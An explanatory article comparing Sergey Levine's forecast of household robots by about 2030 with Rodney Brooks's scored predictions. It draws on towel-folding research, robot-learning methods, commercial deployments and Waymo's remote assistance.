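# When will general-purpose household robots arrive? Robot-learning researchers and their sceptics

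## Who disagrees, and about what kind of robot

A general-purpose household robot is one that could do most of the physical work of running a home (cooking, washing up, laundry) in houses it has never been in, without a separate program for every chore. Researchers call the broader class generalist robots, meaning robots intended to do many different physical tasks, including ones nobody specifically built or trained them for. Single-purpose robots have been in homes since the early 2000s. Rodney Brooks, co-founder of Roomba maker iRobot, writes in a July 2026 blog post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that the company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

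Robot researchers disagree about how long general-purpose robots will take. In a 2025 interview, Sergey Levine, who trains robots on recorded data, estimated that a robot is as likely as not to be able to run a household by itself by 2030. Brooks, who has worked in robotics for about fifty years and has kept a public table of dated predictions since 2018, expects robot hands to remain far less capable than human hands beyond 2036. Much of their argument is about how to get a robot to do anything, and there are two main ways.

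### Folding a towel by writing a program

The classical approach is to model the scene, plan a motion, and control the motors so that the arm carries it out. In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, used this approach to fold a heap of towels. *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010) describes the routine. The robot picked up a towel and turned it slowly in front of two high-resolution cameras while the software estimated its shape. Once the software had found two adjacent corners, the robot folded the towel on a flat surface, smoothing it after each fold. It succeeded in all 50 trials, with towels the team had not shown it before.

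Maitin-Shepard argued that folding was the easy part, because standard factory techniques can fold a towel if you know exactly how it is lying. Getting a crumpled towel into a known position was harder and took the robot a very long time. The software had to match every pixel in one picture to a pixel in another taken from a different angle. Abbeel explained in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) that each match took two or three seconds, and with many angles to cover, finding the first of two corners could take about five minutes.

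Abbeel's group got around this by giving the robot a model of how cloth hangs and a long list of hypotheses, one for each type of garment and each point where the gripper might be holding it. The software then needed to measure only the lowest point of the cloth when it hung from one gripper and its outline when it hung from two. The robot grasped and re-grasped the garment, and each new picture ruled out more hypotheses until one was left.

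The scheme is clever, but people had to think of every garment type in advance. NPR's *Robots are really bad at folding towels* (2015) reported that the Berkeley robot now took a minute and a half per towel, down from 20 minutes, but could still fail on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out onesie. Abbeel told NPR that the things children learn by the age of ten are the hardest to get a robot to do. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, and Levine cites it as readily as the sceptics do.

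Towels are also easier for robots to handle because it hardly matters how hard you pull on them. Force matters a lot when scrubbing a pan or helping someone out of a chair. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, wrote that newcomers repeatedly make the mistake of thinking that robotics means specifying motions. In his view, it means deciding which forces to apply and when, and the motions result from those forces. A classical controller does this by measuring the contact force many times a second and correcting the push.

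### Folding a towel by training a network

End-to-end learning trains a single network to turn sensor readings into robot movements, with few hand-designed steps in between and no hand-written model of the towel.

The work starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements. The operator folds towel after towel with the robot's arms while a computer records the camera images and the movements together. Engineers then use imitation learning, which means training the network to reproduce those demonstrations. Given the same images, it should output roughly the movements the operator made. No one programs in facts about towels, such as that they have corners. The engineers then run the network on the robot, see where it fails, and record more demonstrations of those situations. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, the company Levine co-founded,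 describes the same loop for jobs as different as cooking and manufacturing.

In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* in May 2025, Brooks pointed out that the text for language models was already on the internet, whereas robot companies pay people to do manual tasks for the recordings, sometimes wearing gloves that record finger motions and forces. He thinks the cost of this has priced universities out. He also compared the method to buying a random horse and training it in the hope that it will behave.

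Reinforcement learning is the other main training method. The robot tries the task by itself, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he would like to rely on it for robots already at work, since they could then gather experience without an operator. He was also open to combining it with other methods. While developing the model π0.5, his team found that once the robot was competent enough, they could improve it just by standing next to it and giving spoken-style instructions such as "put the cup in the sink".

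Levine's company trains vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take in camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually build a VLA on a model already trained on images and text. That earlier training supplies general knowledge, such as what a sponge looks like and roughly where it is in the picture. In π0, the company's first VLA, a separate part that Levine calls the action expert generates the movements. Given "clean up the kitchen", the model can first generate intermediate steps in words (pick up the dish, pick up the sponge) and then the movements for each. Movements need a separate part because they are continuous and high-frequency, and splitting them into word-like units would lose precision.

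Patel said the version he saw in 2025 had around two billion parameters and about one second of context. So a robot halfway through folding a pair of shorts had no record of how it had begun the fold. Levine agreed that more memory would help, but compared folding to an Olympic swimmer's stroke, which practice has made automatic.

The trained robot seems to fold better in unusual cases. When Patel turned a pair of shorts inside out during a visit to the company, the robot turned them the right way round before folding them, which is the sort of problem Berkeley's machine could not handle in 2015. Levine described a robot that picked up two T-shirts by accident and threw the extra one back in the bin when it got in the way. It did the same whenever his team repeated the situation. But these are anecdotes from a visitor and a founder, and in October 2026 Physical Intelligence still listed an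 inside-out garment among the problems it and its partners had run into.

The scores don't settle it either, because they aren't comparable. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on real-time VLAs, scores each step of a towel test. Grasping both sides of the towel at the first attempt earns a full point, and needing up to five attempts earns half. A badly aligned fold also earns half a point. The 2010 figure of 50 out of 50 is a count of folded towels, however long each one took.

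Many robots combine learning with hand-written rules. In *All You Need is LUV* (2022), a trained network finds the towel's corners and hand-written rules choose the robot's movements. If the network detects no corners, the robot grabs the cloth at random, shakes it and drops it. If it detects one, the robot drags the towel across the table by that corner. If it detects more than one, the robot grabs the two closest together and flings the towel flat. After that, the robot folds the towel with a fixed motion, without checking it again.

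### The people, and what they sell

Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence in 2024 and is also a professor at Berkeley. His co-founder Chelsea Finn, who took her doctorate there under him and Abbeel, does robot-learning research at Stanford. Karol Hausman, the chief executive, came from Google DeepMind (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Physical Intelligence*, 2026). The company makes models for other firms' robots, and since October 2026 it has let outside developers adapt and run them through a test version of its service. Investors valued it at $11.5bn earlier in 2026, and *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of talks at about $20bn. Because the company has no sales, such a high valuation makes sense only if learned, general-purpose robots arrive reasonably soon, so Levine's forecast is also his company's pitch to investors.

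Brooks has commercial interests of his own. According to his official biography, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1984, ran its AI laboratory from 1997 to 2007, and founded iRobot, then Rethink Robotics (which closed in 2018), then Robust.AI, where he is chief technology officer. Robust.AI makes wheeled carts for warehouses and factories. Brooks predicts that the useful robots of coming decades will have wheels rather than legs, which is close to a description of his own product, and his company presumably loses any customer who decides to wait for a humanoid.

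Brooks himself works with machine learning. He finished a master's degree in the field in 1977, and Robust.AI's carts use neural networks to judge depth, label images and recognise what people nearby are doing, alongside older tools such as geometric path planning.

Brooks also spent the 1980s attacking the classical planners, whose robots built a symbolic description of the world and reasoned about it before moving. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete, so a robot should sense it often and tie perception closely to action. His robot Allen worked in layers. The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from an obstacle, the next made it wander, and a third steered it towards distant places. Researchers who train robots end to end have much the same complaint about hand-written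 descriptions. But Brooks and his students designed their layers by hand, and in a footnote he calls the work "completely unrelated" to neural networks.

Rodney Brooks helped start the humanoid trend he now criticises. In 1993 he and his students started work on Cog, a humanoid meant to learn from its surroundings. Anthony Jules, who runs Robust.AI with him, told Fernholz that the current craze is "kind of his fault" in the New York Times profile *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*.

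Other people in the dispute are just as hard to classify. Ken Goldberg of Berkeley uses learning all the time but doubts that data alone will be enough. He and Abbeel were co-authors of *A geometric approach to robotic laundry folding* (Miller, Van Den Berg and colleagues, 2012), a thoroughly classical paper. Ten years later he helped build SpeedFolding, a two-armed system that folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour, up from three to six for earlier systems. Michigan Public (2022) gave its success rate as 93%. Goldberg also has a commercial stake as a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots.

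Jonathan Hurst came from research on legged walking and co-founded Agility Robotics, whose two-legged robot Digit moves containers in warehouses. The company needs humanoids to be useful, but not necessarily dexterous. Its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Fernholz that he disagrees with Brooks and thinks a general-purpose robot can be worth having well before it has human-level hands. Yann LeCun is sceptical of the humanoid companies, though he does not oppose machine learning. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to make neural networks work, and he too has a start-up, built around a different kind of learned model.

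Robot-company executives make predictions too. Elon Musk said in October 2025 that building Tesla's Optimus robot at scale would be an "infinite money glitch", and he expects it to make an excellent surgeon. Brett Adcock runs Figure AI, which has raised almost $2bn since 2022 for its humanoids. An executive's date for his own product is partly a sales target and partly a message to investors, so it tells you little about what roboticists expect. Levine and Brooks also have money at stake, but they explain how they reach their dates, so other researchers can challenge their reasoning. The two groups overlap somewhat, since Hausman is a chief executive as well as a researcher.

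### Four things a forecast can mean

"Household robots by 2030" might mean a laboratory demonstration, like Berkeley's towel-folding robot in 2010. Brooks's rule of thumb is that after a demonstration, a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement to work 99.9% of the time, and about another decade for each additional nine, such as 99.99%.

A "household robot" might mean a product with remote help. The start-up 1X offers a home robot called NEO for $20,000, and its employees use teleoperation, or control from a distance, to make up for what the robot can't yet do. In remote assistance, a distant person only occasionally helps a machine that otherwise acts by itself. Brooks puts Waymo's driverless taxis in this second category, because staff can send instructions to a car that can't handle a situation, such as telling it to ignore a dead traffic light. He considers this a watered-down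 version of what the industry promised, and points out that Robust.AI's machines run with no remote operation. Levine sees human help as a way for robots to improve, because a robot working alongside a person can learn from that person's corrections. He expects this to start a deployment flywheel, in which robots at work collect experience that improves them, so that more of them can be put to work. In 2025 he hoped to see a robot doing one useful job for real customers within a year or two.

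Levine's date of 2030 refers to a product that works unaided, which is a much more ambitious goal. He described telling a robot once that you want dinner at six, laundry done on Saturdays and a check-in about the shopping every Monday, then leaving it to work for six months or a year. Brooks also separates an expensive product from an affordable one. Even for a robot that can do no more than find its way around almost any American home, his dates for the two are five years apart.

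The last meaning is wide adoption. Brooks argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* in August 2026 that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that hardware takes longer. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Fourteen years later the company had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which he considers tiny next to the number of cars in the city. Levine could be right about an unaided robot in 2030 even if most homes wait decades for one, as Brooks predicts. Levine said he wasn't prepared to give a percentage when Patel pressed him on what share of physical work robots would be doing in five years.

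## Sergey Levine's forecast of robots that run a household by about 2030

The year 2030 came up in response to questions in Levine's podcast interview in September 2025. After he described a robot working for months from one standing instruction, Patel asked him by what dates he would think such a robot 25%, 50% and 75% likely to exist. Levine gave none of the three dates. He said developers would not finish everything in the laboratory until "come 2030-something, you get a robot in a box", and that he preferred to think about when the deployment flywheel would start. He said that could be very soon, because a robot can be deployed earlier if its job is narrower.

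Patel returned to the robot housekeeper, and Levine now said it was probably single-digit years away, if "we're a bit lucky and everything kind of goes as planned". Patel tried to narrow this to a specific year by asking whether the median was more than five years and less than ten. "I think five is a good median," Levine replied. Patel converted this to 2030 in his introduction to the episode.

The remark about luck makes the estimate hard to interpret. A median already has to allow for bad luck and failed plans, so a date that depends on things going well is more optimistic than a true median. Without the other two percentiles, we also can't tell how surprised Levine would be if there were still no such robot in 2033. His looser claim of single-digit years is easier to hold him to, and that period ends in 2035.

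If you asked for a particular salad one evening, the robot Levine described would look up the recipe and go out to buy the ingredients. It would also keep learning on the job, notice when an unusual situation needed more thought, and fix its own mistakes. Patel concluded that such a robot could also do most blue-collar work by 2030, but Levine did not endorse that claim. Patel then guessed from revenue that language models were doing about a thousandth of the world's knowledge work, and asked whether robots would be doing the same fraction of physical work in five years. Levine declined to give a percentage because he didn't know enough about the whole range of physical labour.

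### Why he thinks five years could be enough

Levine first argues that the basic methods work. By September 2025 his company's robots could fold laundry, and go into an unfamiliar home and try to clean the kitchen. He called this the very early beginning, useful mainly as a check that the basics were solid. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), he described an earlier experiment that had impressed him. About a year before the company started, he and his colleagues asked 33 other laboratories for their robot data, trained one model on all of it, and sent the model back to a few of them to compare with their own systems. On average its success rate was 50% better, even though each laboratory had spent a long time tuning its system to its own task. The tasks were simple ones, such as routing a cable or putting objects in a drawer.

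The research group Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that broadly pretrained models had become the default for robot manipulation, although companies pretrain them differently. Physical Intelligence starts from image-and-text models, 1X from video generation, and Skild AI from simulations of many kinds of robot.

In September 2026, Figure AI published a test in which its humanoids tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Figure was testing its own product, but the comparison supports Levine, since more of the right data made a robot about six times as likely to succeed in an unfamiliar home. The success rate may still be too low for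 household use, because a robot with a 56% chance at each chore would get through three in a row only about 18% of the time, if the failures were independent.

The second step in Levine's argument is that the missing pieces require "the right synthesis" of things researchers already know, rather than profoundly different ideas. He added that synthesis can be as hard as invention. Memory is a good example, because a robot that works for months has to remember more than the last second. Patel pointed out that faster reactions, longer memory and a bigger model all compete for the same computing power. Levine suggested storing the past more compactly, since each camera image is nearly identical to the one before. A robot could store a shopping list as words and the layout of a street as something more like a picture. It could also do some of its computing on a remote machine and switch to a "dumber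 reactive mode" when the internet connection is poor.

These ideas were sensible but still only ideas in 2025. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast published in January 2026, Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence said that the company's models had grown to as many as seven billion parameters. The models planned about 50 time steps ahead, or a second or two.

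Levine himself sounded more cautious by May 2026. He told Heater that there were "fundamental technical challenges yet to be resolved" and that resolving them would take creativity as well as hard work, which suggests a less well-understood problem than a puzzle whose pieces you roughly know.

People who have worked with him also differ about which methods to use. Kyle Vedder, whom Physical Intelligence listed on its team page in April 2026, expects robot learning to follow the recipe for language models. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he describes this as imitation learning on a huge scale, followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Springenberg said the company had done all the reinforcement learning for its model π\*0.6 on real robots. One robot was folding cardboard boxes when a badly perforated shipment arrived, and it kept picking up two sheets at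 once because they stuck together. He doubted that anyone writing a simulator would have included that problem.

Levine's third step is an analogy with coding assistants. The early ones tried to complete a function and got perhaps half of it right. By 2025 the best could write most of a routine change to a program, and programmers trusted them with more as they improved. Levine expects a robot to progress in the same way, from making coffee to running a coffee shop.

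The analogy with coding assistants suits a coffee shop better than a home. Coding assistants took on more work while expert programmers checked their output and could delete mistakes before they did any harm. Levine's household robot has to work while the owner is out, and it would be of little use if the owner had to stay home to watch it wash the dishes.

### How the flywheel turns

Levine's last step is that people who work alongside robots will train them as they work. Patel objected that language models were already in wide use and that no obvious flywheel of use and improvement had followed. Levine replied that there was one, but that it relied on people, because every developer studies what a deployed model does and adjusts it. He thought robots had a small advantage because people can see that a T-shirt is badly folded but may never find out that a chatbot's answer was wrong. The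 person next to the robot also has a reason to help it, because they want the job done.

Physical Intelligence built a version of this loop for π\*0.6, and Springenberg explained it to Sequoia Capital. The robot starts with a model trained on demonstrations and tries to do the job. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to show the robot a better way. The engineers use these marks to train a value function, a network that predicts at any moment whether the attempt will succeed. Training then makes the robot more likely to repeat actions that improve the predicted outcome and less likely to repeat those that worsen it. In one case, the prediction dropped 30 or 40 steps before a robot pushed the coffee holder into an espresso machine at a bad angle, earlier than Springenberg could see the mistake coming on the video.

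The loop more than doubled the robots' working speed at folding boxes, making espresso and folding laundry. One robot served coffee for 13 hours. The team had earlier found that performance levelled off if they only recorded more demonstrations of the same kind. When one robot pressed the coffee grounds down so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table, 30 to 50 corrected attempts were enough to make it press more gently.

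Sonya Huang of Sequoia then asked whether getting better at pressing coffee made the robot better at folding boxes. Springenberg said it didn't, but the same method could be repeated for each task. He expects some improvements to spread between similar tasks as the models grow, and the value function already did better when it learned from several tasks. Karol Hausman, the company's chief executive, added that each round of broader pretraining made new tasks easier to learn.

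This seems to me the weakest part of the case for 2030, because a loop that has to start again for every chore will produce a robot that folds laundry very well but can do little else around the house. The loop may also start early but improve robots slowly. Levine told Heater that a model learns very little from some repetitive jobs after a few hours, and that the best jobs for learning are full of surprises the robot can just about handle. But narrow, repetitive jobs are the ones companies can give robots first.

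### Why household robots might not repeat the history of driverless cars

Google began its driverless-car project in 2009, and Patel remembered watching the demonstrations as a teenager. He asked whether a good household demonstration in 2030 would just mean another ten years of waiting. Levine agreed that handling objects is in some ways much harder than driving, but gave three reasons to expect a faster start.

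One is perception. In 2009 engineers could hand-tune a vision system for an impressive demonstration, then struggle to make it work somewhere new. Learned systems now cope with unfamiliar places far better. Levine called this only an argument for 2025 being a better year than 2009. Even that may be generous, since driverless-car companies could adopt better perception as it arrived and still took years to open in a handful of cities. They also had to handle rare events, and Springenberg said that robots too face a "really, really long tail" of things that can go wrong, which his team didn't yet know how to deal with completely.

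Levine also argued that a robot can usually correct its mistakes. No one would send a teenager out to learn to drive alone, but plenty of parents let a child wash the dishes without standing over the sink. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up, finish the job and learn from the experience. Hausman made the same point to Sequoia Capital with a number, saying that 95% reliability is fine for many tasks because you wouldn't mind if the robot folded every hundredth item badly. (At 95% it would be every twentieth.)

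How much a robot's mistakes matter depends on who has to correct them. Wulfmeier, a former Google DeepMind researcher who heads an AI laboratory at the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, told Fortune (2026) that 80% accuracy is basically useless in a real warehouse. If a robot needs a person even once an hour, he said, automating the work often stops making financial sense. Nomagic sells its experience with working robots, so he has a reason to stress how hard reliability is. His figures are about businesses, and a family might tolerate more mistakes. But a family that has to rescue its robot every hour can't leave it unattended for a day, let alone six months.

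A robot also has to detect its own mistakes. Levine told Heater about a kitchen-cleaning test in which the robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor without breaking it, picked it up and put it away with the clean ones. Some mistakes also create a different job. If a robot drops one peanut butter sandwich in ten, Levine said, it can't just make another, because it may have to fetch a mop. He described handling all such problems as basically equivalent to the whole problem of AI.

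The plate is also relevant to his remaining reason, common sense. A driverless car in 2009 could not have worked out what happens when you walk across a floor with a "slippery" sign on it. A language model can make a reasonable guess, so a robot built on one doesn't have to learn by falling. Levine made this argument in September 2025, but eight months later he named common sense as one of the hardest things still missing. 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on a later podcast appearance, reports the same view, that the difficulty has moved from controlling the robot's body to teaching it to make decisions.

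Levine regards this as progress, and he has a point. Two years earlier, his company was struggling to make basic movements work reliably. A robot that puts a dirty plate in the rack has at least managed to wash it and pick it up off the floor. He also thinks poor decisions are a better problem to have than clumsy movements, because developers of language models face similar problems and robot researchers can borrow their tools. If he's right, household robots will benefit from progress that other companies are paying for. But the robot that put away the dirty plate came from a company that already builds its robot models on a language model, so the language model's knowledge doesn't automatically carry over to the robot's actions.

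### The forecast that has already come due

Levine also predicted that a robot would be doing one useful job for real customers within a year or two, meaning by September 2026 or September 2027.

Hausman told Sequoia Capital late in 2025 that he and his colleagues had expected to need about five years before a robot could do something valuable in a commercial setting, but had managed it far sooner, about two months before the recording. Levine described the company's own deployments more modestly to Heater the following May, calling them "experiments". One robot had folded boxes for Dandelion, a chocolate maker across the street, and another made coffee for the staff when they ordered it over the office chat system.

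The partners' robots are better evidence. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that run its models for paying customers. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. Ultra reported one full shift at 96.4% autonomy. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) relayed Levine's figure of 92% for the laundry robot. Weave measures autonomy as a share of working time, so at 92% a remote worker controls the robot for about five minutes of every hour.

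One remote worker can look after several robots, so five minutes of help an hour costs much less than it would with someone standing by each machine. Weave and Ultra evidently think this arrangement is worth selling, though needing that much help sounds hopeless by Wulfmeier's standard.

By October the range of jobs had widened. Physical Intelligence showed a partner's wheel loader, with nobody in the cab, filling a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah. After four days of work with Physical Intelligence's tools, another firm had its robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly. Some users had trouble with their network connections, which matters when the model runs on a distant computer. The partners had paying customers, but Physical Intelligence itself still had no revenue.

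Levine's prediction, as he worded it, came true within about five months. He never said that the robot had to work without help or in a home, and Patel had even suggested folding thousands of boxes as the sort of job Levine might have in mind. This was easy compared with the robot housekeeper, but it happened sooner than he predicted, whereas a forecaster who was too optimistic about everything would have predicted it too soon.

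There are also signs of a data flywheel, in which robots improve by learning from their own work. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the pretraining of its model, the laundry robot missed 42% fewer grasps and needed half as many interventions per load. Adding Ultra's data likewise raised the number of items its robots packed per hour. In both cases, data from a job improved the robot at that same job. A household robot would need something closer to transfer between jobs, but neither company reported whether a model that had folded more laundry was any better at packing boxes.

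### What other people have said about dates

In his May 2026 interview with Heater, Levine again described a robot housekeeper that works for months at a stretch, but this time he gave no year for it. Hausman has been cautious about homes in particular. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said they may not be among the best places to deploy robots yet, because robots would have to adapt so much to new surroundings and because homes raise questions of privacy and safety.

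Levine's co-founder Chelsea Finn has been vaguer about timing. In Brumfiel's article *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (March 2025), she said that "in the long term" she wanted to develop robots that operate intelligently. Ken Goldberg discussed timing at length on The Investor's Podcast, in *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (December 2025). He agreed with Brooks that robotics may have lost its way. The episode's summary lists tying shoelaces as still too complex for robots but gives no year for when that might change.

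Levine is unusual among robot-learning researchers in giving a date at all, and he had to be persuaded to give it. Executives offer dates more readily. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in 2026 that the industry's equivalent of ChatGPT was two or three years away, or perhaps five to ten if things went badly, according to 机器之心. That would put the breakthrough between about 2028 and 2036, and it would still fall far short of a robot that can run a household.

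The longest estimate also comes from an executive, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. In December 2026 he said that home chores were 20 to 30 years off (Shao, 2026, *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*). That means 2046 at the earliest, 16 years after Levine's median. Agility sells its robots to warehouses, so a distant date for homes doesn't threaten its business, and may even help it compete with rivals that are promising customers household robots.

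## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions of 2018 and their results

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published three tables of predictions on his blog, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He thought the public expected far too much far too soon, and that pundits rarely had to answer for being wrong. So he put dates on his predictions and promised to score himself every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will have just turned 95.

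Brooks uses three labels. NET ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before the given year. BY means that it will have happened by that year. A few predictions have both a NET and a BY date. NIML means "not in my lifetime", which Brooks takes to mean not before 2050.

In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) explained how he would colour-code his predictions. A NET 2019 prediction turns green if the event did not happen by the end of 2018, and red, for too pessimistic, if it did. A BY prediction turns blue, for too optimistic, if the event has not happened by the predicted date. He reserved a paler blue for green NET predictions whose events still hadn't happened years later.

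In January 2025 Brooks (2025) added a category he calls "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived ahead of his date, but in a weaker form than their makers had promised. He mostly has in mind machines that were supposed to work without people but turn out to have hidden human help. Flying cars are another example, because in 2018 he meant a car that could drive on roads and also fly, whereas companies now use the term for electric helicopters with no wheels.

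### The robot predictions

Four entries in Brooks's robotics table are relevant to household robots. He last reviewed them in July 2026, in a post he called a house cleaning.

| Prediction | Dates given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 ("I hope!") | Open |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps | Laboratory NET 2026; expensive product NET 2030; affordable product NET 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet; both product dates open |
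| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| A robot that takes a package the last ten yards, from the vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory NET 2025; deployed NET 2028 | No laboratory demonstration yet; deployment date correct, called 18 months early |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) saw real progress in suction grippers, which had become much better at picking things out of jumbled piles. He wrote that jointed hands had improved very slowly and that learning methods had failed to speed this up. He also noticed that a year earlier he had forgotten to assess his predicted date for a laboratory demonstration of a package-delivery robot. He now doubted that anyone would deploy such a robot this decade.

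He made the two calls early because more than eight of the ten years had gone by without visible progress. They seem safe enough, since for either to be wrong, some company would have to get from no solid demonstration to a deployed robot before the end of 2027. His view of the evidence hardened a little over the six months. In January he wrote that a few laboratories had shown robots helping elderly people with one particular task. In July he asked for a demonstration that "works again and again", and said there was none for even a single task.

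Brooks decides for himself what counts as a demonstration. In 2019 a car manufacturer and a humanoid-robot company released a film in which a humanoid climbs out of a van and delivers a package to a front step. Brooks calls it an early piece of "humanoid robot theater". He had predicted delivery inside the front door, so the film would not have met his criterion even if he had accepted it as a real demonstration.

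Brooks's verdict of "no laboratory demonstration" for getting around a home is more debatable, because it depends partly on which robots he counts. In January 2026 he ruled out small four-legged robots because, he said, they flail their legs, are unsafe near children and can't do anything useful once they arrive. The 2018 prediction, however, requires only that a robot can navigate the house. He does have other objections, such as that four-legged robots slip and can't open unfamiliar doors. He is more generous to Amazon's wheeled Astro, which he tried before its launch. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) reports that Astro could map an unfamiliar house within minutes and without help, but couldn't climb a step.

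Brooks complained in July that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people around. Figure AI's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, published two months later, and Physical Intelligence's attempts at cleaning unfamiliar kitchens are a fair answer to that. They are much weaker evidence about navigation. A count of finished chores doesn't show how a robot would cope with a staircase, because it can fold towels or make a bed without going near one.

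A convincing demonstration now wouldn't hurt Brooks's forecast anyway. He said no earlier than 2026, and it is 2026.

He also wrote in July that his two product dates for this robot, 2030 and 2035, were "in real danger" because nobody had shown the ability in a laboratory. Taken literally, this is backwards, because the lack of a demonstration makes a product before 2030 less likely and a forecast of "no earlier than 2030" safer. Brooks evidently also thinks of his NET dates as rough guesses of when things will happen, and many of his readers probably do too. But a rough guess can be too early or too late, and he marks NET dates as wrong only when the event comes early.

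### Driverless taxis, his best-tested case

Brooks gave dates for several stages of driverless taxis, and a company has since built a large service. He expected the first service in a major US city no earlier than 2022, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day. He expected services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and in fifty of the hundred biggest no earlier than 2028. He expected a taxi that could collect and drop passengers wherever they liked, even within a restricted area, no earlier than 2032.

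The dates for the number of cities have held up well. Waymo started a taxi service with no human driver in the cars in Chandler, Arizona, in 2019 and opened it to the public in October 2020. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, refused to count it because the cars still had remote overseers. He also noted that Waymo was aiming for only 100 rides a week by the end of 2020. The service would not have met his prediction anyway, since he had specified a major city and Chandler is a suburb of Phoenix.

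By the end of 2025 Waymo was in five cities (San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta) and planned to add five more in 2026. It would then have to grow fivefold in a single year to reach fifty before 2028, so in July Brooks declared that prediction settled before its date as well. He counted services with remote helpers, although in 2018 he had meant truly driverless cars. He deserves some credit for this, because it made his forecast easier to prove wrong.

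Brooks's tables gave the date for the first city as NET 2022 up to January 2021, but from January 2022 they gave it as NET 2021. He has since written that he never changed the text of those columns. The change looks like a copying error, which an outside scorer would probably have caught. It doesn't affect the verdict, because no such service existed by the end of 2021 either.

The 2032 date is hard to score. Waymo gave four million rides in 2024, and in January 2025 Brooks wrote that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had described, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He didn't mark himself wrong, because people were still helping the cars, but he added "hemming and hawing" to his scoring that year.

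#### What the remote helpers do

Waymo relies on customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who advise stuck cars, and gig workers who earn around $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

Brooks thinks he saw the remote staff intervene in November 2025. A delivery truck was parked outside his house on a steep San Francisco hill with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, and an empty Waymo was about to squeeze past it. Brooks had to walk straight at the car three times to make it back up. After a pause, the car turned halfway round, stopped, and then drove off up the hill. He infers that a person had finally looked at the scene and told the car where to go.

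A power cut on 20 December 2025 showed how much the service depends on this help. Traffic lights failed across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a backlog of requests delayed the replies. Stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions, and the company had to pause the service. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could go ahead more decisively. Household robots that shared a pool of remote helpers would face the same delays if many got stuck at once.

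#### Whether Waymo kept the promise

Brooks didn't say in his 2018 post whether a car with remote help is driverless. He settled that in his first scorecard, in January 2019, before Waymo had succeeded, when he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely".

But Waymo's staff don't operate the cars remotely in the ordinary sense. Brooks says they give advice, such as telling a car to move into the next lane to get round a truck that won't move. The car does its own steering and braking. By January 2021 he was disqualifying any service that had a remote overseer, whereas his earlier standard had ruled out only remote driving.

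One of Brooks's two better arguments is that his prediction was about arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, while Waymo chooses where to stop. It has left him half a block from home in the rain. In his August 2026 post on time scales, he described a ride that ended somewhere other than his house even after he had spent over 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

The other argument is about money. In 2018 Brooks wrote that his milestones for driverless cars were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", whose owners were "actually making money". His January 2026 scorecard puts Waymo's revenue at about $350m a year and mentions a possible stock-market valuation of around $100bn, but gives no profit figure. If profit is the test, remote help matters because it costs money, so he now regards the rate of human intervention as the number to watch. The companies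 don't advertise that rate. He has repeated reports of one intervention every mile or two, but doesn't say how this was measured.

Since 2024, passengers in San Francisco have had most of what Brooks said they wouldn't get before 2032. It is still unclear whether Waymo has the business he described, and the wording of his prediction gives him a case for leaving it open. But a reader in 2018 who relied on his date to judge when taxis would run with an empty driver's seat would have been off by eight years.

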